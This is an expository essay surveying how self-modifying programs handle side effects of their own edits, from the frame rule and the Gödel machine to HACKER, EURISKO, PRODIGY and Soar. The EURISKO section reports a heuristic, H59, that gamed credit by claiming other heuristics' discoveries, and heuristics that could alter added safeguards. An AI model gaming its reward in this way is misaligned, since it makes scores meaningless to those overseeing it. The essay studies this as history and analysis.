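Take two memory cells, at addresses x and y, that both contain 5. We write x ↦ 5 for "the cell at x contains 5". The command [x] := 7 puts 7 in the cell at x, so we can prove:

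{x ↦ 5} [x] := 7 {x ↦ 7}

The frame rule then gives us the other cell for nothing:

{x ↦ 5 ∗ y ↦ 5} [x] := 7 {x ↦ 7 ∗ y ↦ 5}

With an ordinary "and" in place of ∗, this reasoning would be unsafe. The names x and y might refer to the same cell, in which case writing 7 at x would change what is at y. The ∗ excludes that possibility. (The rule also requires that C doesn't reassign any variable that R mentions.)

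R could describe a million other cells, and one use of the frame rule would prove that the whole description still holds after C runs. STRIPS only assumed that whatever an action's lists didn't mention stayed the same. In separation logic, {P} C {Q} already implies that C touches only the cells that P describes, apart from any it allocates while running. A command that also wrote to y would not satisfy the statement about x, so that statement could not be proved for it.

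People who write software specifications had already run into the frame problem. If a specification requires only that a procedure add $10 to an account, a procedure that adds the $10 and deletes another customer's account satisfies it. *On the frame problem in procedure specifications* (Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter, 1995) addresses this by adapting Schubert's explanation closure to state, for each item, which procedures can change it and when. Such a statement has to take account of every procedure in the program, whereas a proof that uses the frame rule needs to consider only the cells that one piece of code uses.

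Most logics for programs assume that code stays fixed while it runs. In 2007, Cai, Shao and Vaynberg dropped this assumption and treated code as ordinary data in memory, so that ∗ can separate one procedure's text from another's just as it separates x from y. They had in mind code such as boot loaders, which load an operating system, and just-in-time compilers, which write machine code while a program runs. They proved their logic sound in Coq, a program that checks proofs, and used it to certify a series of self-modifying programs that run on standard processors or a simulator.

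In the scheduler, replacing CREDIT changes only the cells that hold CREDIT's text. Suppose somebody has proved, from STORE's text alone, that STORE saves every entry it receives. That fact can go into R, and so can the fact that PICK chooses the heuristic with the highest score, so both survive the edit. But "PICK will choose A in cycle 2" can't go into R, because it depends on the score table and therefore on what CREDIT will write there. The frame rule doesn't apply to it, and shouldn't, because the edit makes it false.

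This is more informative than the dependency graphs, which marked PICK as affected but did not show which facts about it still held. It also takes more work, because someone has to specify and prove what each procedure does, and any new procedure that EDIT creates needs its own specification and proof.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical program, the Gödel machine, that finds proofs itself and makes only those rewrites to its own code that it has proved useful.

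The machine's state, s, is a string of bits that the hardware updates in small steps. Part of s is the software, p. At the start, p contains an ordinary problem solver, which deals with the environment, and a *proof searcher*. The goal is to maximise a utility function u, such as the expected total reward r from the present until the machine's life ends at time T:

u(s, Env) = E[r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env]

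Env is the state of the environment, and E stands for the expected value. The proof searcher works from six kinds of axioms:

- Hardware axioms describe how each step of the computer changes s.
- Reward axioms give the cost of each computation and output, and the value of inputs that count as reward or punishment.
- Environment axioms restrict which inputs may follow which outputs.
- Uncertainty axioms supply the usual mathematics of arithmetic, probability and strings.
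- Initial state axioms describe what s contains at the start, including the machine's own code.
- Utility axioms define the goal.

A program can contain a description of itself without circularity because, as Schmidhuber points out, it can include instructions for printing its own text.

The searcher tries *proof techniques*, which are programs that write proofs. It gives more time to those with a higher starting probability, normally the shorter ones. In phase i, a technique with probability P gets 2ⁱ × P steps, so one with probability 1/8 gets 4 steps in phase 5 and 128 steps in phase 10. Schmidhuber proves that this search takes at most a constant factor longer than the fastest suitable technique alone. But the constant can be enormous. If each instruction comes from a set of ten, a technique 20 instructions long has a probability of 10⁻²⁰, and the constant is around 10²⁰.

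A proof technique also writes a program called *switchprog*, which would carry out the rewrite. It then tries to prove a *target theorem* about it:

u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁)]

The formula means that, at a time t₁ in the near future, the machine's expected utility is higher if it hands control to switchprog than if it carries on as it is. When the last line of a proof has this form, the machine checks that there is still time before t₁ and sets switchbit to 1. It waits until t₁ has passed and then starts switchprog, which may overwrite any part of p, including the proof searcher. The machine has no other way to start switchprog.

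Carrying on as before includes searching for better rewrites, so the target theorem compares the present rewrite with everything the searcher might find later. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal for the given utility function, provided the axioms are consistent. He adds that a proof of the target theorem also covers all later self-modifications the present one affects, because the expected utility includes their consequences.

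### The axioms must already cover the effects

The Gödel machine handles the logical frame problem for its own memory with hardware axioms, which determine how every bit changes from one step to the next and hence which bits stay the same. Such axioms are realistic because computer designers specify exactly this. The machine relies on axioms about the environment and the rewards for the effects of a rewrite on the world, but nobody has a specification of the world to copy those axioms from.

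Suppose the scheduler were a Gödel machine with ten cycles left, and it considered the new CREDIT. The edit raises the total number of entries from 15 to 51 and cuts the number of useful ones from 10 to 1. If the axioms reward every entry, the machine can prove that the edit is an improvement, and it will make the edit. If they reward only useful entries, and also specify which entries the owner will find useful, the machine can prove that the edit does harm. Without that specification, it can prove neither. The search for a proof only derives what follows from the axioms, as R1D1 did with its facts about the wagon, so it adds no information about the owner.

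Schmidhuber allows the designer to use weaker axioms, which might, for example, state only that the environment follows some computable probability distribution. Weaker axioms are more likely to be true, but the machine can prove fewer rewrites beneficial from them, and Schmidhuber accepts that it must ignore any improvement it can't prove. Stronger axioms allow more proofs, but if one of them is false, the machine may make a harmful rewrite based on a valid proof.

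The machine can get facts without deriving them only through a special instruction, which turns the present contents of a part of memory, including inputs from outside, into a theorem. Schmidhuber remarks that running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it does. The instruction doesn't work on parts of memory that change while the machine is reading them, such as the pointer that tracks which instruction is running. It also records only what has already happened, whereas the target theorem is about what will happen after the rewrite.

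Some rewrites should be easy to justify. Schmidhuber gives the example of doubling the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines. The change takes almost no time compared with the machine's lifetime, so it is worth making even if the machine can't calculate the exact utilities. This is plausible because the subroutine still computes the same thing, and nobody has to predict how the owner will react. Rewrites that change how the machine acts on the world lack this advantage.

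Schmidhuber also considers the objection that, because of Rice's theorem, only trivial improvements might be provable. He replies that the theorem is about infinite domains, while a typical Gödel machine will encounter a limited number of events in a limited lifetime. This is a fair reply to the objection about undecidability, but it does not reduce the computation needed to find the proofs.

### Trusting a successor

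A further problem arises even if all the axioms are true. Fallenstein and Soares's *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* describes an agent with two parts. A *suggester* proposes an action together with a proof that it is at least as good as some default action. A *verifier* checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the proposed action; otherwise it takes the default. One action the agent can consider is rewriting itself.

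Suppose this agent wants to install a successor that has a better suggester and the same verifier. By examining the code, it can establish that the successor will depart from its default only when it has a valid proof. To conclude that the successor will choose well, it needs to add that whatever the successor proves is true. If the two agents use the same formal system, T, and □φ means that T proves the statement φ, the agent needs this principle for every φ:

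□φ → φ

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system T of this strength cannot prove □φ → φ for every φ, where □φ means that T proves φ. If φ is "0 = 1", the principle implies that T does not prove 0 = 1, which means T is consistent, and no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem gives a stronger result. If T proves □φ → φ for a particular φ, then T also proves φ. So if T proved that the default is the worst possible policy whenever T proves it is, T would also prove that the default is the worst possible policy.

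Fallenstein and Soares call this the *Löbian obstacle*, a name they take from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. The agent can rely on any proof it has already found, because it can check the steps itself, but it can't approve in advance the proofs its successor has yet to find. As a result, it may be unable to justify an obviously safe rewrite.

Giving the agent the principle as an extra axiom makes T inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares use the *procrastination paradox* to illustrate what can go wrong. An agent has to press a button at some point, and it makes no difference when. It considers waiting one step, after which it will be in the same situation with the same code. It reasons that at the next step it will either press the button or have proved that it will do so later. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent concludes that it can wait. The same argument works at every step, so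 the agent never presses the button.

One partial solution uses a stack of formal systems. T₀ is ordinary set theory, and each later system adds axioms saying that whatever the system below it proves is true. An agent that starts with T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅, and so on, so the agent can rewrite itself seven times before it has to stop. A more promising solution uses an endless sequence of systems in which each system can prove that the next is right, but only about certain statements. These have the form "for every time t, such-and-such is true up to t", where a program can check each case. Fallenstein and Soares give the example that the AI does not destroy the world up to time t. This approach permits unlimited rewrites for some kinds of utility function, but they still regard a fully satisfying solution as an open problem.

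They also admit that it isn't realistic for an agent to reason about its surroundings by formal logic, but they think self-improving systems will probably use logic when they need great confidence about their successors' code. The trouble may not be confined to logic, since they report that the procrastination paradox also arises in a system that uses probabilities instead of proofs.

According to Fallenstein and Soares, the Gödel machine also runs into the obstacle, because it can't prove the consistency of another Gödel machine that uses the same axioms. They add that it can't even prove that a rewrite is strictly better than carrying on without it. The machine would then still be a Gödel machine, and if its axioms were inconsistent, it could accidentally "prove" that it should switch to the best possible policy, and do so.

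This seems too strong as a claim about every possible rewrite. In another of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine gets the most reward by repeatedly pressing a lever, so it only has to abandon a long set-up phase and start pressing. The new program is a simple loop that proves nothing, so the old one doesn't have to rely on its proofs. If every step without a press loses reward for good, even a perfect policy adopted later can't make up for the delay, and the machine can prove that it should switch now. But the loop will not improve itself again. The obstacle applies when the successor must keep looking for improvements, as reflective bootstrapping requires.

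The Löbian obstacle is separate from the frame problem. The verifier's text stays the same, and the agent can prove that it does. The agent can't prove that the system it shares with its successor is consistent, but it couldn't prove that before the edit either. So a program that predicted every side effect of its edits would still face the obstacle if it required proof that its successor's reasoning was sound.

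### A model in which edits have no side effects

Some formal work on self-modification leaves out side effects. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, ask what happens when an agent that can rewrite itself makes small mistakes. In their model, taken from *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, each action has a part that affects the world and a part that chooses the agent's next policy.

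Both papers assume *modification-independence*. If two histories of everything the agent has done and observed differ only in their records of the policies it chose, the agent must have the same beliefs about what it will observe next, and assign the same utility, in both cases. Tětek and colleagues also assume that a self-modification has no direct effect on the environment.

The earlier paper calls the assumption about beliefs "mainly a technical assumption" and considers it reasonable if the environment can't respond to changes inside the agent. But the assumption matters a good deal for side effects, because it means that installing a new policy changes only the agent's later choices. In the scheduler's case, the new CREDIT could overload the computer or lead the owner to restore the old version only through what the scheduler did afterwards.

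Under this assumption, the earlier paper shows that the ability to self-modify does no harm to an agent that plans perfectly and judges future changes by its present goals. Tětek and colleagues show that this fails for an agent whose choices fall slightly short of the best. Suppose that each step yields a utility between 0 and 1, that the agent multiplies future utility by γ for each step of delay, and that its initial policy is within ε of the best possible. By step t, its modifications may have cost it as much as this, measured in value from step t onward:

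min(ε / γᵗ⁻¹, 1 / (1 − γ))

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the possible loss is 0.01 at step 1 and about 1.7 at step 50. From step 67 on, it is 10, the most the agent could have gained. The loss can grow because the agent gives very little weight to a disaster far in the future when it chooses its first modification. These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent will lose this much.

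Inaccurate beliefs are less dangerous in the model, since the losses they cause don't grow over time. This isn't reassuring for a program that can't predict the effects of its edits very well, because modification-independence keeps those effects out of the agent's beliefs. Edits in the model have no side effects, so the agent can be wrong about the world but not about what else an edit will change.

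### Proofs in self-modifying systems of 2026

*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes a working agent that rewrites its own workflow and tools. The agent proves theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A trusted copy of Lean checks each proof, so the agent can't raise its score by claiming proofs it hasn't found. The benchmark problems get harder as the agent improves.

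These proofs establish mathematical theorems, not that a rewrite will help. Lean can confirm that the rewritten agent solved a certain problem. Whether the agent will do better on future problems is a performance property, and a higher benchmark score is only evidence for it.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out an "introspective self-improvement program" for language models and argues that it is equivalent to a Gödel machine, and that Schmidhuber's guarantee of optimality therefore carries over. If the equivalence holds, the guarantee's conditions should carry over too, including axioms about the environment and a proof for each rewrite. Neither work describes a running program that proves its rewrites useful before making them. Other recent agents test their rewrites instead.

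## How symbolic programs that changed themselves coped with side effects

Researchers who built self-modifying programs in the 1970s and 1980s rarely had a proof that a change would help, so they had to find easier ways to foresee damage or catch it quickly. One of the earliest of these programs was HACKER, which Gerald Sussman built at MIT. It wrote small procedures for stacking toy blocks and repaired them when they failed. In *Progress Report*, Sussman (1973) attributed the appeal of an automatic programmer to "the promise of massive bootstrapping", but he set that subject aside to describe how the repairs worked.

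### HACKER's patches

HACKER's world has a table, some blocks and a hand that lifts one block at a time, so the hand can't lift a block with another on top. HACKER starts with a single procedure for putting block X on block Y. The procedure calls PUTON, a built-in command that moves a block. PUTON requires X to have a clear top and Y to have space, and a comment beside the call lists both requirements.

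Suppose HACKER is asked to put block A on block B while block C is on A. PUTON returns an error. HACKER checks the comment, finds that the top of A isn't clear, and changes the procedure so that it achieves both prerequisites before calling PUTON. It has no procedure for clearing a block, only a definition of a clear block as one with nothing on it. From this and a few coding tricks, HACKER writes a loop that moves everything on A somewhere else. The loop calls the procedure for putting one block on another, so it can also clear a tall tower. Sussman pointed out that HACKER had got a general routine out of one failure, and he hoped that perhaps 50 such coding tricks would cover almost all programming knowledge.

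The patch doesn't break the cases that already worked, because HACKER uses the command ACHIEVE for each prerequisite, and ACHIEVE first tests whether its goal is already true and does nothing if it is. When A is clear and B has space, the longer procedure moves the same block to the same place as the short one did. HACKER never has to check this, because it follows from the form of the patch.

HACKER also adds comments to its patches as it writes them. One comment marks the new code as preparation for the call to PUTON, and others give the condition each piece of code should achieve. These comments are dependency records about the program's own text.

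### Protecting what is already done

Sussman's colleagues described a worse kind of failure in the *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973*, a funding request to the US Defense Department's research agency. A program has to put a blue block on a green block that has a pyramid on it. It clears the green block by moving the pyramid onto the blue block, but then the hand can no longer lift the blue block.

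Sussman wanted advice that would apply outside the world of blocks, unlike "never put anything on a block you are about to move," so he added an operation called *protection* to the programming language. Before HACKER works on a subgoal, it protects every known requirement of the larger goal. Here the larger goal requires the blue block to be clear, so putting the pyramid on it violates a protection.

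Austin Tate's thesis on planning programs (Tate, 1975) describes how HACKER runs each new plan in simulation and protects every goal it achieves for as long as the plan depends on it. If a later step makes a protected goal false, HACKER compares the trace of the run with its stored types of trace that can lead to such a violation. If it finds a match, it edits the plan accordingly and simulates it again. It also records troublesome traces that match none of these types, so that it can avoid them in future.

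This partly solves the relevance problem with little computation. HACKER checks only whether a move has made something on a short list false, rather than examining everything the move changes. If Dennett's R1D1 had worked this way, it would have spent no time on the colour of the walls, but it would have needed "the battery is away from the bomb" on its list. HACKER can fill its list automatically because its goals and PUTON's prerequisites are already written down.

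### The three-block problem

HACKER can detect a side effect and still have no good way to avoid it. In Tate's example, which Sussman had called an anomalous situation, C starts on A, and B is alone on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. HACKER doesn't find the three moves that would achieve this: C to the table, B onto C, then A onto B.

1. It tries A on B first, which means moving C to the table and then putting A on B. To put B on C it now has to clear B, which undoes the protected goal of having A on B.
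2. It reverses the order and puts B on C, while C is still on A. To put A on B it has to clear A, which breaks up the stack it has just made.
3. With both orders blocked, it allows a violation. The resulting plan has five moves: C off A, A onto B, A off B, B onto C, A onto B.

STRIPS produces the same five moves without detecting that it has undone its own work. HACKER detects the damage both times, but it can only reorder whole goals. The short plan clears A for one goal, switches to the other goal, and then returns to the first. Tate designed his planner, INTERPLAN, to consider orders that mix steps from different goals.

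Allowing a violation and redoing the work is acceptable with blocks because HACKER can always put A back. Tate gives a problem where this would not work. A robot has to carry something red out of a room, and everything by the door is red. It also needs a key at the door to get out, but its pickup action takes an unspecified selection of whatever is in a place. Once it has put keys by the door, it can no longer be sure of picking up a red object there. A program that edits itself can damage its own editor in a similar way. If EDIT breaks EDIT, the scheduler loses the procedure it needs to restore the old version.

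### A patch that works and is still bad

Sussman also considered a patch that solves the immediate problem but would cause trouble elsewhere. HACKER has to put both A and B on a larger block, C. It puts A in the middle of C, the default because it is the most stable position, and this leaves no room for B. It can't take A off, because A's place on C is protected. So it adds a strategy of pushing A to the edge, and B then fits.

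If A had been carrying another block, though, pushing it would have meant pushing a tower. Sussman's remedy was to treat moving the same object twice in a row as a sign that the program should have put it in the right place the first time. HACKER lets the run finish, looks through its record of moves, and edits the step that first placed A so that A goes to the edge immediately. The edit changes only that call to the procedure, so all other calls keep the default position.

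HACKER doesn't have to predict the towers to detect this warning sign, because the double movement is in the record of a successful run. But somebody had to notice that double movements usually indicate a mistake, and in January 1973 Sussman had not yet coded this part of the debugging.

Sussman's thesis, *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* (1973), describes HACKER, a system that improves with practice. It looks in an "Answer Library" for a procedure that fits the problem, writes a new one if it finds none, and may generalise the new procedure and add it to the library. In the examples from the progress report, HACKER edits only its procedures for handling blocks. Sussman supplied the coding tricks and debugging knowledge himself. HACKER could therefore get better at stacking blocks without getting better at writing patches, and reflective bootstrapping requires the latter.

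Protection would not have helped the scheduler either, because the scheduler has no test for useful entries. HACKER can detect that A is no longer on B because "A is on B" is a formula it can test. If the owner had added a test for useful entries and protected its result, a ten-cycle simulation would have immediately revealed the change to CREDIT.

### Finding a loop before running it

Another MIT student, Ira Goldstein, planned a monitor that would find certain side effects by examining a program's text. The *Proposal* gives a small example, COUNTDOWN, which prints a number, subtracts 1 and calls itself again, stopping at 0. The programmer then changes the 1 to a 2. Starting from 7, the program now prints 7, 5, 3, 1, −1 and so on, and never stops. The line that stops the program at 0 is unchanged, but the count now skips 0 whenever it starts from an odd number.

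The monitor could find by algebra that the program never stops when K is a positive odd number, because K − 2X = 0 then has no whole-number solution for X. Goldstein's group preferred reasoning closer to a person's, that subtracting two never turns an odd number into an even one. They acknowledged that the halting problem rules out an infallible monitor, but thought that many accidental loops, and possibly most, have very simple causes. They also said that the novice programmer whose work the monitor checks could be another program. Such a monitor would give a self-modifying program a way to predict mistakes, but only of the kinds that somebody had described to the monitor.

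### 3-Lisp and the state of the interpreter

Brian Cantwell Smith's 3-Lisp, a version of the programming language Lisp, gave programs much deeper access to themselves. In *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages Volume I*, Smith (1982) aimed to show how a system could reason "effectively and consequentially" about its own inferences. Smith (1984) later explained that such a system needs an account of itself that is systematically connected to the system it describes. Without that connection, the account is as useless as a drunk's talk about the evils of drink when he doesn't realise he is talking about himself. Programmers had often written Lisp interpreters in Lisp, but these did not let a running program inspect its own state from moment to moment.

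Maes describes in *Computational reflection* how 3-Lisp provides this view. A program can call a *reflective function*, which runs at the level of the interpreter and receives two extra pieces of data, the *environment* and the *continuation*. The environment is the list of variables and their present values. The continuation is the rest of the computation, which the interpreter was going to carry out with the function's result. The reflective function can read and change both, and when it finishes, the interpreter continues with the changed versions.

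Maes gives an example in which a program divides x by y but may not have a value for y. An ordinary function could not handle this, because the missing value causes an error before the function starts. The reflective function looks y up in the environment and, if it finds nothing, supplies 1. With x = 36, the program returns 36 if y has no value and 3 if y is 12.

The interpreter is itself a program with a state, so a reflective function can call another one that inspects the level above, and so on without limit. Smith's design is in principle an infinite tower of interpreters, each running the one below. In practice, an interpreter written in another language replaces the tower, and its designer has to make sure it behaves the same way.

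### Whether access brings prediction

This access is exact but, as in other reflective languages, it covers only the program's present state. Suppose a reflective function replaces the continuation with one that only prints "done". The division never happens, and neither does anything due to follow it, such as saving the day's entries. The program could have examined those steps first, because the old continuation contained them. But a continuation is code waiting to run, so the program has to run it or analyse it to find out what it would do.

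Smith's 3-Lisp doesn't supply a predictor, but this isn't a defect in its design, because he was building a language. A programmer could write a predictor in 3-Lisp and would have excellent data to give it.

Maes thought that reflection makes a program harder to predict. The behavior of one level depends on its own code and on the code of every reflective level above it. Someone who reads a program can no longer be sure what it will do, because by the time it runs, the program may have changed or a different interpreter may be running it. She recommended a discipline for using reflection safely, but admitted that nobody yet knew what it should be.

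One of Maes's own examples shows how easily a change at the upper level can go wrong. It uses *meta-rules*, which choose between ordinary rules. Two rules apply at the same time. Rule 1 would make p1 true and p2 false, and rule 2 would make p1 false and p2 true. A meta-rule detects the conflict and selects rule 2, even though the program's stated goals include making p1 true. This is a toy example meant only to illustrate the mechanism, so one shouldn't read much into it. Still, the mechanism works as Maes describes, and no part of it compares the choice with the goal.

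Access is more useful for catching trouble during a run. Maes describes a facility in another dialect, Zeta-Lisp, that lets a program watch for an event and respond to it. Her example searches upward through a family tree of data, from each node to its father. If somebody has accidentally made a node its own ancestor, the search loops until the computer runs out of stack, the memory it uses for unfinished calls. A handler intercepts the overflow and follows the fathers again, recording each node it passes. If it meets a node twice, it halts the search and reports the loop. Otherwise, the tree is just very large, and the search continues with a bigger stack.

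The handler had to use a loop, since a recursive version would also have overflowed the stack. Checks on self-modifying programs have the same problem, because the change may have damaged something the check relies on. Maes mentions another drawback. A program that handles its own errors stops reporting them, so the programmer may never find out that a variable had no value, even when that was a sign of a real mistake.

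### EURISKO

Maes notes that no reflective system can modify all of itself and still run, so it always has some kernel it can't change. Douglas Lenat, then at Stanford, protected more code from changes by his program after it found a way to cheat.

Lenat described the program EURISKO in a 1983 article. It searched for new concepts in several subjects, including mathematics, microchip design and a war game about fleets of spaceships. Its fleets won a national tournament in 1981 and again in 1982. EURISKO worked by applying heuristics, which it could also apply to other heuristics to produce new ones.

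Lenat stored each heuristic as a *unit*, a record with named slots. Maes describes records of this type, which are called "frames" but are unrelated to the frame problem. In her example, a record of John's age has slots for the value, the facts it was worked out from, and the facts that depend on it, such as whether John is an adult. If somebody changes the age, the interpreter marks the dependent facts as undefined.

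EURISKO's units had separate slots for the parts of a heuristic, such as a quick test of whether it might apply, a fuller test, and the actions to take. Another slot held the heuristic's worth, a number up to 1,000. Dividing heuristics into slots partly answered McCarthy and Hayes's point about Friedberg's mutated programs. A random change to machine code rarely means anything, but replacing the contents of one slot with something of the same kind often gives another usable heuristic. Slots made sensible changes easier to find, but they did not show what effects those changes would have.

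One of the first heuristics that EURISKO created, H59, soon had a worth of 999. Lenat was excited, but couldn't see what it was doing that was so good. He eventually found that whenever another heuristic made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, so EURISKO gave H59 a share of the credit.

The scheduler could acquire a heuristic of this kind. Suppose each entry carries a list of its authors, and CREDIT gives 10 points to every author on the list. A new heuristic, C, writes no entries of its own but adds its name to each entry that A writes. After ten runs of A, both have gained 100 points. CREDIT's text is unchanged and it still does what the text specifies, but a high score is no longer a sign of useful work.

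Lenat also reported a heuristic that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated. By luck, that heuristic was one of the first EURISKO eliminated, which solved the problem. A different order of deletion would have removed much of what the program had learned.

### Settling the matter by decree

Lenat found it particularly hard to prevent tricks like H59's. EURISKO's heuristics had full access to its code, so they could alter any safeguard he added. He finally created a *protected core*, a small body of code that the rest of the program could not modify.

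For the text of the core, this is the simplest possible solution to the frame problem. If CREDIT is in the scheduler's core, its successor state axiom no longer has to mention any causes of change:

Text(CREDIT, t, do(a, s)) ↔ Text(CREDIT, t, s)

In words, no action changes the text of CREDIT. The program doesn't have to predict or prove this for each edit, because the designer has left no action that could change it. But the restriction must be enforced. If EDIT can still write anywhere in memory, a comment saying not to modify CREDIT won't protect it.

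The decree can keep the scoring rule fixed, but the rest of the program can still change what the rule is applied to. C collected its points without altering CREDIT, so protecting CREDIT's text alone would not have stopped it. To stop C, the designer also has to protect the list of authors, for instance by putting RUN in the core and letting only RUN write to the list. Even then, a heuristic can collect points by writing blank entries under its own name, because CREDIT gives points for those as well.

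Protecting the core also makes its mistakes permanent. If CREDIT was a poor measure of usefulness, the scheduler can never repair it. The more of the improvement process a designer protects, the less of it is left for reflective bootstrapping to improve. Lenat kept his core small, which seems right if the aim is to let the program develop, but a small core leaves most side effects to be handled some other way.

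### Rules that are correct and slow the program down

H59 gained its worth by cheating, but a change can also do harm when the new rule is correct, as researchers found with programs that learned from their own problem solving. Steven Minton had already warned in 1985 that a planner that saves its plans for later use may be overwhelmed by them. The designers of STRIPS had left this problem open when they hoped it would build new actions out of old ones.

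Minton then worked on PRODIGY, a planner at Carnegie Mellon University. After solving a problem, PRODIGY could use the definitions of its actions to prove why a choice had succeeded or failed. It turned the proof into a *control rule*, which tells the planner to prefer or reject that choice whenever the same conditions hold. Because it comes from a proof, a control rule has a kind of guarantee that EURISKO's heuristics lacked. But the planner has to test the rule's conditions each time it might apply, which takes time even when the rule turns out not to apply.

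Minton called this the *utility problem*, and measured a rule's value as follows:

utility = (average savings × frequency of use) − average matching cost

A rule's utility is the time it saves when it applies, multiplied by the share of tests in which it applies, minus the time it takes to test. Suppose a rule saves 40 milliseconds, applies in 1 test out of 20, and takes 3 milliseconds to test. Its utility is 40 × 0.05 − 3 = −1, so each test slows the planner by a millisecond on average. If the problems change and the rule applies in 1 test out of 5, its utility rises to 40 × 0.2 − 3 = 5. The rule is the same, but its utility measures performance, which depends on the problems people give the planner.

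PRODIGY estimated a new rule's savings from the problem that had produced it. As it solved further problems, it measured how long the rule took to check and how often it applied, and discarded the rule if its utility was negative. Minton tested this on stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms and scheduling work in a machine shop. PRODIGY performed better when it discarded these rules than when it kept every rule it had learned. Measuring each change and reversing the harmful ones was therefore a workable way to handle this side effect.

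A weakness of the formula is that it treats each rule separately. If two rules prevent the same wasted search, each may save 40 milliseconds alone, but the second saves nothing once the first is in place. Jonathan Gratch and Gerald DeJong made this criticism in the early 1990s. Their program, COMPOSER, instead estimated how much benefit a rule would add to those it had already adopted.

Oren Etzioni showed that some of the measuring was unnecessary. His program STATIC produced control rules by analysing the definitions of PRODIGY's actions, without solving any example problems. In a 1993 article, he reported that its rules were up to three times as effective as those PRODIGY had learned, and that STATIC produced them 26 to 77 times faster. In these small, fully described worlds, a program could learn much of what it needed by examining its own definitions before making a change. He also discussed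 when this advantage would not carry over to larger problems.

### Expensive chunks

Soar, an architecture developed by John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom, learned in a similar way. Maes describes how it detects several kinds of *impasse*, in which its rules do not determine what to do next, for instance because they rank two options equally. Soar then sets up a subgoal to resolve the impasse. When it succeeds, it stores the result as a new rule, called a *chunk*, so that it does not need the subgoal next time.

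Chunks reliably reduced the number of steps Soar took. Milind Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom reported in 1990 that total time could still rise sharply, because some chunks were extremely slow to match. They called these *expensive chunks*.

Suppose a program finds routes on a grid in which every point has four neighbours. It learns a chunk, a single rule whose conditions describe any route of six steps by requiring that the present point has a neighbour, which has a neighbour, and so on to the destination. To match the chunk, the program may have to follow 4 possibilities for the first condition, 16 for the second and so on up to 4,096 for the sixth, or 5,460 altogether. For a route of ten steps, the total is about 1.4 million. The chunk is correct, but the program still has to search through possible routes to match it.

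Tambe and his colleagues proposed limiting what a chunk can express. In their restricted language, each attribute of an object can have only one value. A point that had four "neighbours" now has one point to the north, one to the east, and so on. A chunk has to describe a particular route, such as north, north, east. Each condition leaves only one possibility to follow, so six conditions take six look-ups. Soar doesn't have to predict whether a new chunk will be slow to match, because the language rules out such chunks.

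The restriction makes chunks less general, as Tambe and his colleagues acknowledged. One chunk used to cover every route of six steps, but now each of the 4,096 possible sequences of directions needs its own. If Soar learned all of them, and its matcher shared the work for routes that begin in the same way, it would again need 5,460 look-ups. But Soar learns only from problems it has solved, so after 50 routes it needs at most 300. Whether the restriction is worthwhile depends on how often the same routes recur.

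## Competing explanations for why those programs stopped improving

Researchers found ways to limit the rules and chunks that slowed PRODIGY and Soar down, but both programs still eventually stopped improving, as did HACKER and EURISKO. One possible reason is the frame problem. Dennett mentions that opponents of AI, such as Dreyfus and John Searle, were tempted to declare the whole field dead and blame the frame problem. He thought this was unfair, because everyone faces the wider problem and AI deserves credit for discovering it.

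A narrower claim is that the frame problem stopped programs from improving themselves. Dennett and McCarthy each made a remark in the 1980s that supports it, though neither made the claim himself.

### The case for blaming the frame problem

In his 1985 note, McCarthy complained that most programs of the time, which resembled STRIPS, were "unstable with regard to the addition of truths". He meant that a program which draws only true conclusions may start drawing false ones when somebody adds a true fact. When these programs worked, it was because somebody had debugged the particular collection of facts they contained. AI researchers called this *brittleness*. McCarthy thought it resulted from specialisation, which also let a program perform well in a limited domain.

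Suppose a robot's program assumes that each object has one location, so it deletes the old location whenever it receives a new one. It has recorded that the cup is in the kitchen. Somebody then adds that the cup is in the cupboard, which is also true because the cupboard is in the kitchen. The program deletes the first fact and concludes that the kitchen has no cup.

A program that improves itself by adding rules would run this risk with every addition. Suppose a new rule has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disrupting any given old rule, independently of the others. In a program with n rules, the chance that the new rule disrupts none of them is 0.999ⁿ. That is 90% for 100 rules, 37% for 1,000 and 0.7% for 5,000. If the program can't identify the harmful rules beforehand, its growth will eventually stop it from improving.

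Dennett's remark was about programs that rely on stereotypes of common situations. When events depart from the stereotype, such a program may behave absurdly, and its designer adds a provision for that case. Dennett wrote that the program "does not redesign itself", so somebody outside has to do it. He compared this process to natural selection because each repair is small and amounts to a bet that similar cases will come up again. In his view, the stereotypes solve the program's likely frame problems in advance. To learn quickly from its mistakes, the program would also need some of the deeper understanding that people fall back on when their stereotypes fail.

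The two remarks together make a fairly strong case that a program's additions to itself will sometimes break what already worked, and that to repair the damage without a designer, the program would need the same understanding that would have prevented it.

McCarthy replied to Dennett that improving a robot's design is different from telling it relevant facts, and that someone who only supplies facts "need not understand much about how the informee works". This is right for a program that reasons soundly from whatever it is told. But it doesn't apply to the brittle programs in his own note, because someone adding a true fact to one of those has to know how the program works to be sure the fact will do no harm.

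Neither man was writing about programs that modify themselves, which weakens the case. McCarthy also thought the frame problem proper was essentially solved, so he can't have considered it the cause of brittleness. The case therefore has to rest on the wider problem of predicting which consequences matter.

### What the builders blamed

*EURISKO*, Lenat's 1983 article on the program, discusses the frame problem in connection with a much smaller task. EURISKO kept a list of things to do, each with a rating based on the reasons for doing it. Those reasons could become outdated while a task waited, and so could its rating.

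Suppose the top three tasks have ratings of 900, 850 and 800. EURISKO re-evaluates the first, which drops to 780 and moves down the list. It then re-evaluates the second, which drops to 840, and starts work on it. It doesn't need to re-evaluate the third, because 840 is higher than 800 and ratings almost never rise. Lenat called this the "half-frame problem" because the changes go in only one direction, and he considered it efficiently solved.

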